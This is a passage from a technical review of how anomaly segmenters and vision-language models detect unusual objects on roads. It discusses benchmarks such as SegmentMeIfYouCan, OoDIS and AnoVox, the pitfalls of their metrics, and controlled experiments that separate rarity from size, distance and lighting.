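3. For a new image, the software computes a weighted sum for each class: 0.7 times the segmenter's own confidence, 0.2 times the match between the pixel and the class text, and 0.1 times the match between the whole image and the class text.
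4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest sum.

CLIP was trained on captioned pictures of many kinds of tree, so it can still match an unusual tree to "vegetation" when the segmenter alone can't classify it confidently. The method uses text to make the known classes easier to recognise, not to name the anomaly, so less of the background is mistaken for one.

### The two SegmentMeIfYouCan tasks

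SegmentMeIfYouCan, the 2021 benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has a separate dataset for each of its tasks.

| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| What to mark | anomalous objects anywhere in the image | any obstacle on the road |
| Test images | 100, from the web | 327, mostly taken by the researchers |
| Kinds of object | 26 | 31 |
| Examples | animals, unknown vehicles | stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps |
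| Separate anomalous regions | 262 | 388 |
| Anomalous share of the scored pixels | 14% | 0.3% |

In the obstacle task, only pixels on the road are scored, so a false alarm in a tree does not affect the score. The organisers keep the test labels private, and developers submit their predictions to a server.

The obstacle task is meant to cover known classes too, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also anomalous. As a result, neither dataset tests whether a segmenter would mark a known object, such as a child, on the road.

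### What FPR95 hides

The main pixel metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), computed over all scored pixels. Random scoring gives an AuPRC equal to the share of those pixels that are anomalous, which is about 14 out of 100 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3 on RoadObstacle21. Maximum softmax reaches 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21, only about twice the chance level, but its 15.7 on RoadObstacle21 is about fifty times chance.

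The second metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the segmenter finds 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels. This rate is the share of normal pixels that the segmenter wrongly marks as anomalous.

Even when FPR95 is low, nearly all the pixels a segmenter marks as anomalous can be wrong. Suppose 2,000 of an image's 2,000,000 pixels show a box on the road. FPR95 is measured at the threshold where the segmenter correctly marks 95 per cent of those pixels, or 1,900. If FPR95 is 5 per cent, the segmenter also marks 99,900 of the 1,998,000 normal pixels, so precision is 1,900 / 101,800, or about 2 per cent. If FPR95 is 0.05 per cent, it marks 999 normal pixels, and precision is about 66 per cent.

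The same arithmetic shows why FPR95 can't be compared between datasets. Maximized entropy, the most accurate method in the 2021 study, has an FPR95 of 15.0 per cent on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.8 per cent on RoadObstacle21. Given the pixel shares in the table above, about half of the pixels it marks are correct on the first dataset and only about a quarter on the second.

Some researchers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole images and treats normal images as the positive class. Its FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the monitor accepts as normal when it accepts 95 per cent of the normal ones, so it measures missed anomalies rather than false alarms.

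### Scoring regions instead of pixels

A cow close to the camera can cover more pixels than fifty distant boxes, so a segmenter can miss all the boxes and still have a high AuPRC. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions of pixels. For each real region k, they compute an adjusted overlap:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

P stands for all predicted regions that touch k, and A for the pixels of the other real regions. Suppose two cows of 1,000 pixels each stand side by side, and the segmenter covers both with one region of 2,020 pixels. Ordinary overlap would be 1,000 / 2,020, or 0.50, for each cow. The adjusted overlap leaves the other cow's pixels out of the denominator, which gives 1,000 / 1,020, or 0.98. Chan and colleagues consider this fairer because a vehicle needs to locate every anomalous region, whether or not it can distinguish the cows.

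A real region counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold. A predicted region counts as false if the share of its pixels that lie on real anomalies does not exceed the same threshold. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · found / (2 · found + missed + false)

The benchmark averages F1 over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

Region scores are much lower than pixel scores. On RoadAnomaly21, maximized entropy has an AuPRC of 85.5, but at a threshold of 0.5 it finds only 147 of the 262 regions and predicts 421 false ones, about four per image. Even these results are somewhat favourable because, unless developers submit their own masks, the organisers set the anomaly threshold to the value that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, which a vehicle would not have. The organisers also delete predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 on RoadObstacle21, which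 removes many specks that would otherwise count as false.

### Results up to 2026

The table combines results from He and colleagues and from *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). All values are percentages, and lower is better for FPR95.

| Method | Year | Anomalies: AuPRC | FPR95 | F1 | Obstacles: AuPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2017 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.4 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
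| Maximized entropy | 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 28.7 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 48.5 |
| RbA | 2023 | 90.9 | 11.6 | 46.8 | 91.8 | 0.5 | 60.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | 88.7 | 14.6 | 48.6 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 69.8 |
| OoDDINO with RbA | 2025 | 85.6 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 94.5 | 0.05 | 89.9 |
| VL-Anomaly | 2026 | 95.1 | 3.5 | 48.7 | 91.0 | 0.6 | 70.1 |

The best method depends on the metric. VL-Anomaly leads on pixel-level metrics in the anomaly task, while OoDDINO leads on region-level metrics in both tasks. He et al. do not include OoDDINO in their comparison.

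OoDDINO gains its lead by using two thresholds. With a single threshold for the whole image, a low value marks background as anomalous and a high value leaves holes in the object. OoDDINO first runs Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, to draw boxes around likely anomalies, then sets one threshold inside the boxes and another outside. Grounding DINO missed some anomalies, so when Liu and colleagues treated everything outside the boxes as normal, the AuPRC of RPL, another 2023 segmenter, fell from 88.6 to 75.5 on the anomaly task. The full system, which also feeds maps of the segmenter's uncertainty to the detector, raised RPL's AuPRC to 92.1.

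VL-Anomaly builds on Mask2Anomaly, so comparing the two shows what the text adds. FPR95 drops from 14.6 to 3.5 in the anomaly task, which also scores trees and sky, but rises slightly in the obstacle task, which scores only the road. This is consistent with the text mainly helping with background. Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a relabelled part of LostAndFound that scores most of the image, fits less well, because AuPRC rises from 46.0 to 69.5 but FPR95 also rises, from 4.4 to 8.4. The text probably raises the scores of most anomalous pixels further above the background but lowers those of the hardest ones into the background's range, and FPR95 depends on the hardest ones.

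He and colleagues also do not make clear whether their SegmentMeIfYouCan scores come from the test images or from the two public validation sets, which contain only 10 and 30 images.

Some of the test objects may not be new to these networks. Maximized entropy, Mask2Anomaly and VL-Anomaly all train on extra pictures as stand-ins for anomalies, often taken from COCO, which contains cows, sheep and horses. Chan and colleagues allow this and credit the extra pictures with much of maximized entropy's lead. A network that has learned to flag a COCO sheep has an advantage when a sheep appears on the road, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it detects objects that nobody thought to include.

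### OoDIS: counting each sheep

*OoDIS* relabels both SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets and Fishyscapes Lost & Found so that each object has its own mask. The 262 regions in RoadAnomaly21 become 739 objects, because some images show flocks of several dozen sheep. A single mask over the whole flock no longer scores well. The benchmark averages AP over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

Mask2Anomaly scores an AuPRC of 88.7 on RoadAnomaly21 but an AP of only 4.8 on the same images, partly because it merges neighbouring animals into one mask. UGainS has the highest AP of the three methods tested, at 11.4. It picks points in the regions that RbA flags and passes them to Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, which outlines the object at each point. All three methods date from 2023.

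The paper also breaks AP down by object size, across all three datasets.

| Object size in pixels | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly | U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 34.4 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| over 10,000 | 17.4 | 32.2 | 0.1 |

An object of 1,000 pixels is about 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Many objects in the first row are small because they are still far enough away for a vehicle to stop in time. Mask2Anomaly matches UGainS on medium objects and does better on large ones, but it finds almost none of the small ones. U3HS, which uses neither extra pictures nor a second model, fails at every size.

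Whether a system needs to separate the sheep in a flock is debatable. One mask is enough for braking before the flock, as Chan and colleagues imply, but tracking a single sheep that breaks away needs a separate mask for each animal, which is the reason *OoDIS* gives for its stricter test.

### AnoVox: the same methods in a simulator

With a simulator, researchers can ensure that anomalies are absent from the training images. Bogdoll and colleagues built AnoVox in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 178 anomalous objects: 67 oddities such as statues, 53 household items, 33 animals, 12 natural objects such as rocks, 9 falling objects and 4 flying ones. Because CARLA renders both the anomalies and the training scenes, a segmenter can't pick out an anomaly by a difference in image style.

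Bogdoll and colleagues trained RbA on 2,975 normal frames, without any stand-in anomalies. Its AuPRC was only 0.7 overall, 2.3 for big anomalies and 0.01 for small ones. REAL, a lidar method, scored 0.14 and labelled most of a cow as a car. These figures are not comparable with RbA's 90.9 on RoadAnomaly21, because they scored cubes of space half a metre wide instead of pixels, which makes anomalies a much smaller share of the total. They report higher scores on the images themselves. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the missing stand-in anomalies.

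*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) had more success on AnoVox with eight methods designed mostly for industrial inspection. These methods learn what normal images look like, without class labels, and flag whatever differs. The table gives results on a scale from 0 to 1 with DeiT-Small, an image network that all eight can use. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, and pixel AP is another name for AuPRC.

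| Method | F1, whole images | AUROC, pixels | AP, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| CFA | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| PaDiM | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| STFPM | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| FastFlow | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| RD4AD | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| PatchCore | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| SuperSimpleNet | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

PatchCore detects very reliably whether an image contains an anomaly but is very poor at locating it. Its detections could trigger a warning to a driver, but an automated vehicle could not use them to steer around the object. Four methods have the same AUROC of 0.99, although their AP ranges from 0.42 to 0.66. AUROC, like FPR95, can look good despite many false positives, because even a tiny share of the normal pixels can outnumber all the anomalous ones.

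A smaller version of Dinomaly matches the full model's AP of 0.66 and takes 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel processor. The size of the test is a bigger concern than speed. Its 1,850 frames come from only ten scenes, and AnoVox normally places one anomaly in each scene, so the test may contain only about ten anomalous objects. Genilotti and colleagues also do not say whether they kept whole scenes out of the training set. If a model trained on normal frames from the same street, it would spot a new object there much more easily than on an unfamiliar road.

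### How rarely results come by size or type

AnoVox labels every anomaly with a category and one of five sizes, but Genilotti and colleagues don't report scores by category or size. They mention only that Dinomaly tends to miss tiny or distant objects and to mark the wrong places on curves. Chan and colleagues find that all their methods do worse on smaller objects, while He and colleagues give no breakdown at all.

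Liu and colleagues report accuracy by object size for OoDDINO's box detector. On RoadAnomaly21, its average precision is 0.46 for small anomalies, 0.85 for medium ones and 0.87 for large ones, with similar gaps on two other datasets. These figures come from their experiments on individual components. RPL alone scores 88.6 in those experiments but 83.4 in the main comparison, so the component experiments probably used different images, perhaps the ten with public labels.

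Results broken down by size consistently show that small anomalies are by far the hardest to find. There is much less evidence on whether animals are harder to find than debris. Most benchmarks put both into one class, so a single score can hide the fact that a segmenter finds animals but misses debris.

### Knowing that something is there but not what it is

An anomaly segmenter can mark an object that isn't on a predefined list of classes, and a marked region in the lane is reason enough to brake. But the mark doesn't help the vehicle choose between its other options. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VOLA* that a deer and a fallen mattress may both be "unknown", although hitting the deer is far worse. If the only alternative to hitting the mattress is to swerve into another car, the vehicle should probably hit the mattress, but the label "unknown" doesn't give it enough information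 to decide that.

Even if it knew an object's name, the planner would still need a separate rule for each kind of object it might meet, such as mattresses or tyres. VOLA therefore predicts how to treat each pixel. It ranks drivability on seven levels, from places the vehicle cannot go up to its current lane, and vulnerability on five levels, by how serious a collision would be. The system takes image features from layer 19 of 32 in Qwen3.5, a 2026 VLM, before the model writes any text. Each feature covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a small network sharpens the result using the original image.

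Zhang and colleagues trained VOLA on 3,752 frames from CARLA, then tested it on objects absent from those frames. StreetHazards places such objects in simulated streets, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images show real ones. The table shows the percentage of anomalous pixels to which VOLA assigned the correct vulnerability rank. For comparison, each row also shows the best score among four ordinary segmenters trained on the same labels.

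| Rank and examples | Simulated: VOLA | Simulated: best other | Real: VOLA | Real: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: people, cyclists, animals | 54.9 | 48.1 | 77.5 | 69.6 |
| 3: cars, trucks, buses | 55.9 | 44.3 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 2: walls, buildings | 79.2 | 86.9 | – | – |
| 1: light obstacles, roadside structures | 78.9 | 70.7 | 38.3 | 25.8 |

This is one of the few tests that separate living beings from other anomalies. VOLA correctly ranks about three quarters of the pixels belonging to living beings in real images. The figure for Mask2Former, one of the four ordinary segmenters, is 20.4 per cent, although it is among the best on familiar street scenes. VOLA's training labels don't include the animals, but the vast number of web images used to train Qwen3.5 surely do. The result therefore suggests that a VLM's general knowledge carries over to driving, but it may not hold for objects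 that are also rare on the web.

VOLA is weakest on light obstacles, the group that would most likely include a mattress or tyre. In real images, it gives the wrong rank to more than 60 per cent of their pixels. Recall doesn't show the direction of these errors, which matters because ranking a tyre as an animal would make the vehicle too cautious, while ranking it as empty space could cause a crash.

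VOLA marks 98.6 per cent of the real anomalous pixels as non-drivable, and the four ordinary segmenters do about equally well, but this drivability test is lenient. A segmenter that mistakes a cow for a building still passes, because buildings are non-drivable too. Because the score counts pixels, large objects also dominate it. The number of images is uncertain, since the SegmentMeIfYouCan test labels are private and Zhang and colleagues do not specify which images they used.

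VOLA also does not predict movement, so a deer standing still and a deer about to jump get the same rank. Its ranks would help a vehicle decide what to avoid first, but nobody has yet connected it to a planner.

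## Controlled experiments on why unusual objects are missed

The objects that models miss usually differ in several ways from those they find. The strollers in nuScenes, for example, are rare and often half hidden. A controlled experiment changes one factor and keeps the rest of the test the same.

| Possible cause | What the experiment changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples in training | number of training examples of an object | the object and the test images |
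| No place on the class list | the list of names | the images and the model |
| Expectations drawn from the scene | the scene around the object | the object, its size and its visibility |
| Small size or distance | distance from the camera | the object, the scene and the weather |
| Information encoded but not used | where researchers look for the answer, inside the model or in its reply | the image and the question |
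| Answers drawn from text habits | the image, which researchers may remove altogether | the question |

Researchers have run good versions of the last three experiments. The first and third are harder, and nobody seems to have done either properly for road scenes.

### How often an object's name appears in training captions

Researchers can use the labels in nuScenes to count the strollers in a detector's training set. For a VLM, they have to estimate the count because it learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures without class labels. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) made such estimates for LAION, a public collection of these pictures, in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*.

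1. A language model lists other names for the object, such as "running shoes" for "sneaker".
2. Software searches all captions for any of these names. For the 400-million-picture version of LAION this takes about 60 gigabytes of text, whereas the pictures would take up about 10 terabytes.
3. A second language model compares each caption with a definition of the object and discards the caption if the word means something else. "Tiger shark swimming in water" doesn't count as a tiger.
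4. The number of remaining captions is the estimated frequency.

The researchers checked the third step on 32 pictures per object and reworded the definitions until more than 85 per cent of the captions it kept were correct. This check finds captions that should not count, but it misses pictures whose captions leave out an object they show. Many street photographs, for example, must contain a stroller that their captions don't mention.

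On ImageNet, a set of 1,000 classes of animals and everyday things, accuracy on each class closely followed its estimated frequency in the training data. CLIP recognised up to 80 per cent of the images overall but less than 10 per cent for more than ten classes, including the night snake. The researchers could not count the captions in CLIP's training data, which are private, but CLIP did badly on much the same classes as models trained on LAION. GPT-4V and LLaVA, which newer models have since replaced, also failed to recognise a night snake.

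Rare names often belong to narrow categories, though, and a night snake is easy to confuse with other snakes, so a correlation can't show whether the rare name or the visual similarity causes the errors. Parashar and colleagues tested the effect of the name by replacing each class name in the prompt with its most frequent synonym. For instance, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. Accuracy rose with the same images and model, so part of the loss came from the word rather than the object's appearance. Similarly, an open-vocabulary detector that misses a shopping cart when prompted with "pushable-pullable object" might well find it when prompted with "shopping cart".

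They then collected the same number of LAION images for each class (for example, 500) and trained a simple classifier on the VLM's existing image features. Combining this classifier with the renamed prompts improved accuracy further. The features evidently contained information about rare classes that the class names alone had not captured.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counts more strictly. An image-caption pair counts towards an object's matched frequency only if software finds the object's name in the caption and an image-tagging model separately finds the object in the picture. This excludes captions that name something the picture doesn't show. The paper concludes that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more data. If every tenfold increase in examples brought the same gain, going from 100 to 1,000 would take 900 new pictures, and the next equal gain would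 take 9,000.

Neither method distinguishes a mattress in a bedroom from a mattress on a motorway. A web-trained model's training data probably includes thousands of pictures of the first and very few of the second, and it is unknown which number matters for driving.

Among studies of detectors trained on labelled drives, Ma and colleagues came closest to an experiment on how often a class appears in training. They added the nuImages pictures, but these also brought more varied streets and more examples of every other class. The effect of the class list is easier to isolate. Miller and colleagues changed only the list of names between their two runs, so the list caused the wrong labels in the second run.

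### Image pairs that differ in one object

A VLM has three main parts. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. If the answer is wrong, the fault may lie in any of these parts.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used images from the CARLA simulator to look for the cause of these failures. In one set, each pair of images shows the same road in the same weather, with and without a pedestrian ahead. A second set uses a traffic barrel instead. Other sets vary the number of objects, which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, which way a pedestrian or bicycle faces, and which of a truck's blinkers is on. The objects are placed at up to six distances between 5 and 50 metres,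 with 500 images for each possible answer at each distance.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the vectors inside six small models. To test for a pedestrian, they average a layer's vectors into a single vector f, and the probe computes

z = w · f + b

and reports a pedestrian if z is above zero. The weights w and the constant b come from 400 training images with a pedestrian and 400 without. The 100 test images come from a simulated town that the probe has not encountered. A successful probe means that a simple weighted sum is enough to read the pedestrian's presence from that layer. At the last layer this is a strict test of what the model can use, because only one linear step remains before it chooses a word.

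Comparing the probe with the model's reply distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the probe on the last layer fails too, so the information did not reach that layer in usable form. In a cognitive failure, the probe succeeds but the model still answers wrongly. The table gives the percentage of correct results at 5 metres, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Pedestrian: answer | Pedestrian: probe | Barrel: answer | Barrel: probe | Blinker: answer | Blinker: probe |
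|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 99.0 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 87.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 99.6 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.0 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| VST-3B, supervised training | 92.0 | 99.7 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 98.1 |
| VST-3B, reinforcement learning | 91.0 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 99.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 89.2 |

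The clearest cognitive failures occur with the blinker. InternVL3.5 answers at chance level, although a probe can recover the right answer from its last layer almost every time. Failures to identify the direction in which a pedestrian is walking are mostly perceptual, as the models answer correctly 45 to 53 per cent of the time and probes reach only 60 to 67 per cent.

The barrel columns are the most relevant to unusual objects. Barrels are probably rarer than pedestrians in the training data, and at 5 metres both are large in the picture. The probes detect the barrel almost perfectly in all six models, yet four of the models answer less accurately about barrels than about pedestrians. This is consistent with rarity affecting how a model uses what it has encoded. The difference is small, with average accuracy of 93.8 per cent for pedestrians and 90.7 for barrels, and Qwen3-VL is more accurate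 about barrels. The difference also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked the question without listing the possible answers, and took whichever one the model rated more probable, the averages fell to 87.3 and 78.5.

Theodoridis and colleagues found that some of the gap between probe and answer arises when near-duplicates of an answer split its probability. Suppose a model gives "Three" a probability of 0.35, "Two" 0.30 and the fragment "tw" 0.15. It answers "Three", although "Two" and "tw" total 0.45. In other cases, they could not explain the gap this way.

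A further experiment tested whether the models use the information that the probes find. The researchers asked each model to describe an image, then added the probe's scaled weights to the vectors inside the model and asked again. When they pushed Ovis2.5 towards "no person", it described the same road, barn and cornfields but left out the person. For pedestrians, this worked in at least 94 per cent of cases for every model. The test was lenient, since the researchers tried several strengths and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, but the result makes it unlikely that the link between probe and answer is a coincidence.

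The experiment could use an image only if the model's first description mentioned the object, so the counts also show how often each model mentions an object without being asked about it, though the experiment was not designed to test this. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, mentioned the pedestrian in 40 of 50 descriptions but the barrel in only 5, even though its prompt asked for potential risks. VST with reinforcement learning mentioned the pedestrian every time and the barrel in 38 of 50. Yet DriveFusionQA had correctly answered every direct question about a barrel at that distance, so a yes-or-no test would not show that it usually leaves the barrel out of its descriptions.

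### What distance does to the encoding

The same images isolate the effect of distance. For both objects, the probes are almost perfect from 5 to 20 metres and get worse from 30 metres on. Most of this loss occurs in the vision encoder. The language model recovers part of it in its middle layers, presumably because it also receives the question, which identifies the relevant object. In Ovis2.5, the guessing-corrected accuracy of the pedestrian probe at 50 metres rises by 32 per cent between the first and last layers of the language model. Training on driving questions did not help, as DriveFusionQA follows much the same pattern as the general models.

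At longer distances, the probes do better on pedestrians than on barrels. Theodoridis and colleagues offer two explanations, that barrels are smaller and that they appear less often in training, but do not separate the two effects. At 30 metres, the pedestrian's box measures 49 by 92 pixels and the barrel's 34 by 43, about a third of the area.

Comparing the objects at equal size in the picture would help separate the effects of size and rarity. An object's width and height in the picture are both inversely proportional to its distance, so a barrel at about 17 metres covers as many pixels as a pedestrian at 30. At the distances in the study, a barrel at 20 metres covers roughly 3,300 pixels, fewer than the 4,500 of a pedestrian at 30 metres. If the probes are almost perfect for barrels at 20 metres and worse for pedestrians at 30, then barrels are no harder to encode than pedestrians of similar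 size, which would favour size over rarity as the explanation. But each probe also learned from hundreds of labelled images of its object, which may make up for rarity in the model's own training, so the models' answers are a better place to look for an effect of rarity.

Both objects are common on or near roads, not anomalous like a mattress or a kangaroo. The images are simulated, although the pedestrian probes still scored between 81.5 and 97.6 per cent on 168 real nuScenes images. All six models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, a limit the researchers chose to suit the computers in vehicles. Larger models may behave differently.

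### Animals, barriers and landing planes in reconstructed streets

To test whether expectations about a scene cause errors, researchers need to put things where they don't belong. Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*, built a simulator called DriveSim that reconstructs nuScenes streets in 3D and inserts digital objects into them. They added animals, static objects and aeroplanes landing or flying overhead, then asked models whether the car could keep moving in its lane. Each model saw 20 videos per question, each shown as grids of three, six and nine frames, for a total of 60 answers per question. The results are dated because newer models have replaced all six that were tested.

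| Model | Animals and objects | Planes | Car moving forward or backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-v2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

VLMs don't always fail on unusual objects. The three large models often reached the right decision about an animal or object in the road, and they did better on this than on the basic question of whether their own car was moving forward.

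The score of 0.80 may overstate GPT-4V's ability. MiniGPT4-v2 gave the same answer to every forward-or-backward question. If it also gave one answer throughout here, its 0.20 means that the opposite answer was right four times out of five, so a model that always said "the car cannot keep moving" would also score 0.80. With the planes, too, the models tended to advise against continuing, whether or not the plane was landing. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that they had judged the plane's path. There was no control showing the same street with an ordinary car or with nothing in the lane.

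The evidence on expectations is stronger for motion. In a test where half of the videos showed a car moving backward, GPT-4V answered "forward" for every video, Claude 3 for 86.7 per cent and GPT-4o for 75.8 per cent. Sreeram and colleagues then placed a barrier in front of a reversing car. GPT-4V described the barrier as more distant in each successive frame, which implied that the car was reversing, but still concluded that it was moving forward. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the training data, in which cars nearly always drive forward.

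In another test, the models had to choose among three coloured paths, some of them blocked by an object. Claude 3 chose correctly in 9 of 20 cases, and in 11 after the researchers added "while avoiding obstacles" to the prompt. A gain of two cases is too small to show much. If it is real, at least some of the errors occurred because the model detected an object but didn't take it into account, rather than because it missed the object.

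Measuring how a scene affects the recognition of a particular object would require showing the same object in different scenes, such as the same deer at the same size on a forest road and in a tunnel. None of the work above does this. OODBench makes a similar comparison and reports that accuracy falls by more than 20 points on objects that are weakly tied to their scene, but its two groups differ in their objects as well as their scenes.

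### Questions that models can answer without the picture

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on text habits is to remove the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with 12 VLMs using DriveBench, a benchmark with 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving and 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and text alone. The models did about as well with text alone as with clean images. They produced plausible descriptions of scenes they had not been shown, and the usual scoring methods, including grading by GPT, often accepted these descriptions.

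One reason is that some answers are much more common than others. DriveBench takes its questions from DriveLM-nuScenes, in which "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about what the car will do next. A program that always gives this answer would beat many real models on these questions. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers. They also dropped questions that depend on several frames or very subtle cues, and favoured images that GPT-4o could interpret. The balanced set is fairer, but this filtering probably removed some of the small and distant objects on which models fail.

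Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) ran related tests on six open models in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, using 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions concern a driver's decision, such as whether to turn on the headlights. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image, the models still performed strongly and often gave confident advice instead of responding that nothing was visible.

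The researchers also separated questions whose right answer is "yes" from those where it is "no". These are the percentages of correct answers for scenes in different weather and light.

| Model | All questions | Right answer "yes" | Right answer "no" | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 36.6 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 48.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 43.2 |
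| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 44.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 73.4 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM's answers are mostly "no". Moondream's answers lean towards "yes", which is usually correct for questions about using lights and lowering speed at night. It scores 80.2 on night scenes and 36.6 on clear days.

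The skew in DriveLM also appears in the questions about nuScenes scenes. Qwen2.5-VL scores highest on these, with 78.8 per cent overall, 51.3 per cent where the right answer is "yes" and 88.0 per cent where it is "no". These figures imply that "no" is the right answer about three quarters of the time, so a program that always said "no" would score about 75 per cent, more than any of the other five models.

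Negated questions test whether the word "not" affects a model's answers. A model that ignored it would give the same answer to a question and its negation, so its score on negated questions would be 100 minus its score on the originals. Moondream would score 39.9 by this calculation, and it actually scored 36.6. LLaVA-OneVision scored 44.2 against a predicted 21.7, so the word does affect its answers some of the time. Only Qwen2.5-VL scored well above 50, and it too fell to 56.8 on the nuScenes questions. Rewording a question without changing its meaning had less effect on the weather scenes, where the models kept their answers in 78.5 to 87.1 per cent of cases.

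In a last test, Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to 24 clear-weather scenes. On average, the models changed their answers in 29.2 per cent of the pairs, from 13.4 per cent for Moondream to 39.3 per cent for PaliGemma. The researchers read a low figure as a sign that a model isn't using the image. But some answers should stay the same, since fog changes the right answer about headlights but not about whether a traffic light is present. The figure also counts wrong changes along with right ones, and PaliGemma, which changes its answers most, is far from the most accurate model.

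These habits can raise or lower a model's score on rare objects. A model that answers "yes" to any question about danger will appear to detect every kangaroo, while one that answers "no" by default will miss them all, even those it has encoded well. Showing each scene with and without the animal reveals both habits.

### Bad images of ordinary objects

Glare and fog produce covariate shift, not semantic shift. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added four kinds of damage to the same images and compared each model's accuracy on the damaged images and the clean originals. The table shows the results for NuScenes-QA-mini, where many questions are about particular objects and their number or position.

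| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

Glare lowers Qwen3.5's accuracy by almost 13 points, and fog lowers it by less than 2. Its confidence doesn't fall to match under glare, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 49.5 to 63.4 points. DriveFusionQA does slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones, which is hard to explain if it relies much on the image. On questions from French driving theory tests, no kind of damage changed any model's score by more than about 2 points. The models may be robust on these questions, or they may be answering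 from general knowledge of traffic rules. Testing them with blank images would have distinguished these explanations.

A model could pass all of these tests and still fail on a mattress in perfect light, and the reverse is also possible. A recording of a deer at dusk combines both kinds of shift, an unusual object and poor light, so a low score on it doesn't show which one caused the errors.

### How to separate rarity from size, distance and lighting

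| Study | What it changes | What it shows about rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues | the name in the prompt | effect of a rare name, but not of a rarely pictured object |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | presence of an object, distance | little, because the less common object is also the smaller one |
| Sreeram and colleagues | objects and animals placed in a street | little, because no common object takes their place |
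| Xie and colleagues | image quality, presence of the image | nothing directly |
| Gangisetty and colleagues | weather, wording, presence of the image | nothing directly |
| Mammen and colleagues | image quality | nothing directly |

Only the renaming experiment isolates any form of rarity, and it did not use road scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues isolate the effect of distance for two objects. None of these studies compares a rare object with a common one of the same size, in the same place and light.

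For a detector that researchers can train themselves, the cleanest design makes the same object common in one training set and rare in another. Take strollers and shopping carts. Detector A trains on 5,000 strollers and 50 carts, detector B on 50 strollers and 5,000 carts, and everything else in the two training sets is identical. Both then take the same test. With invented results:

| | Strollers found | Carts found |
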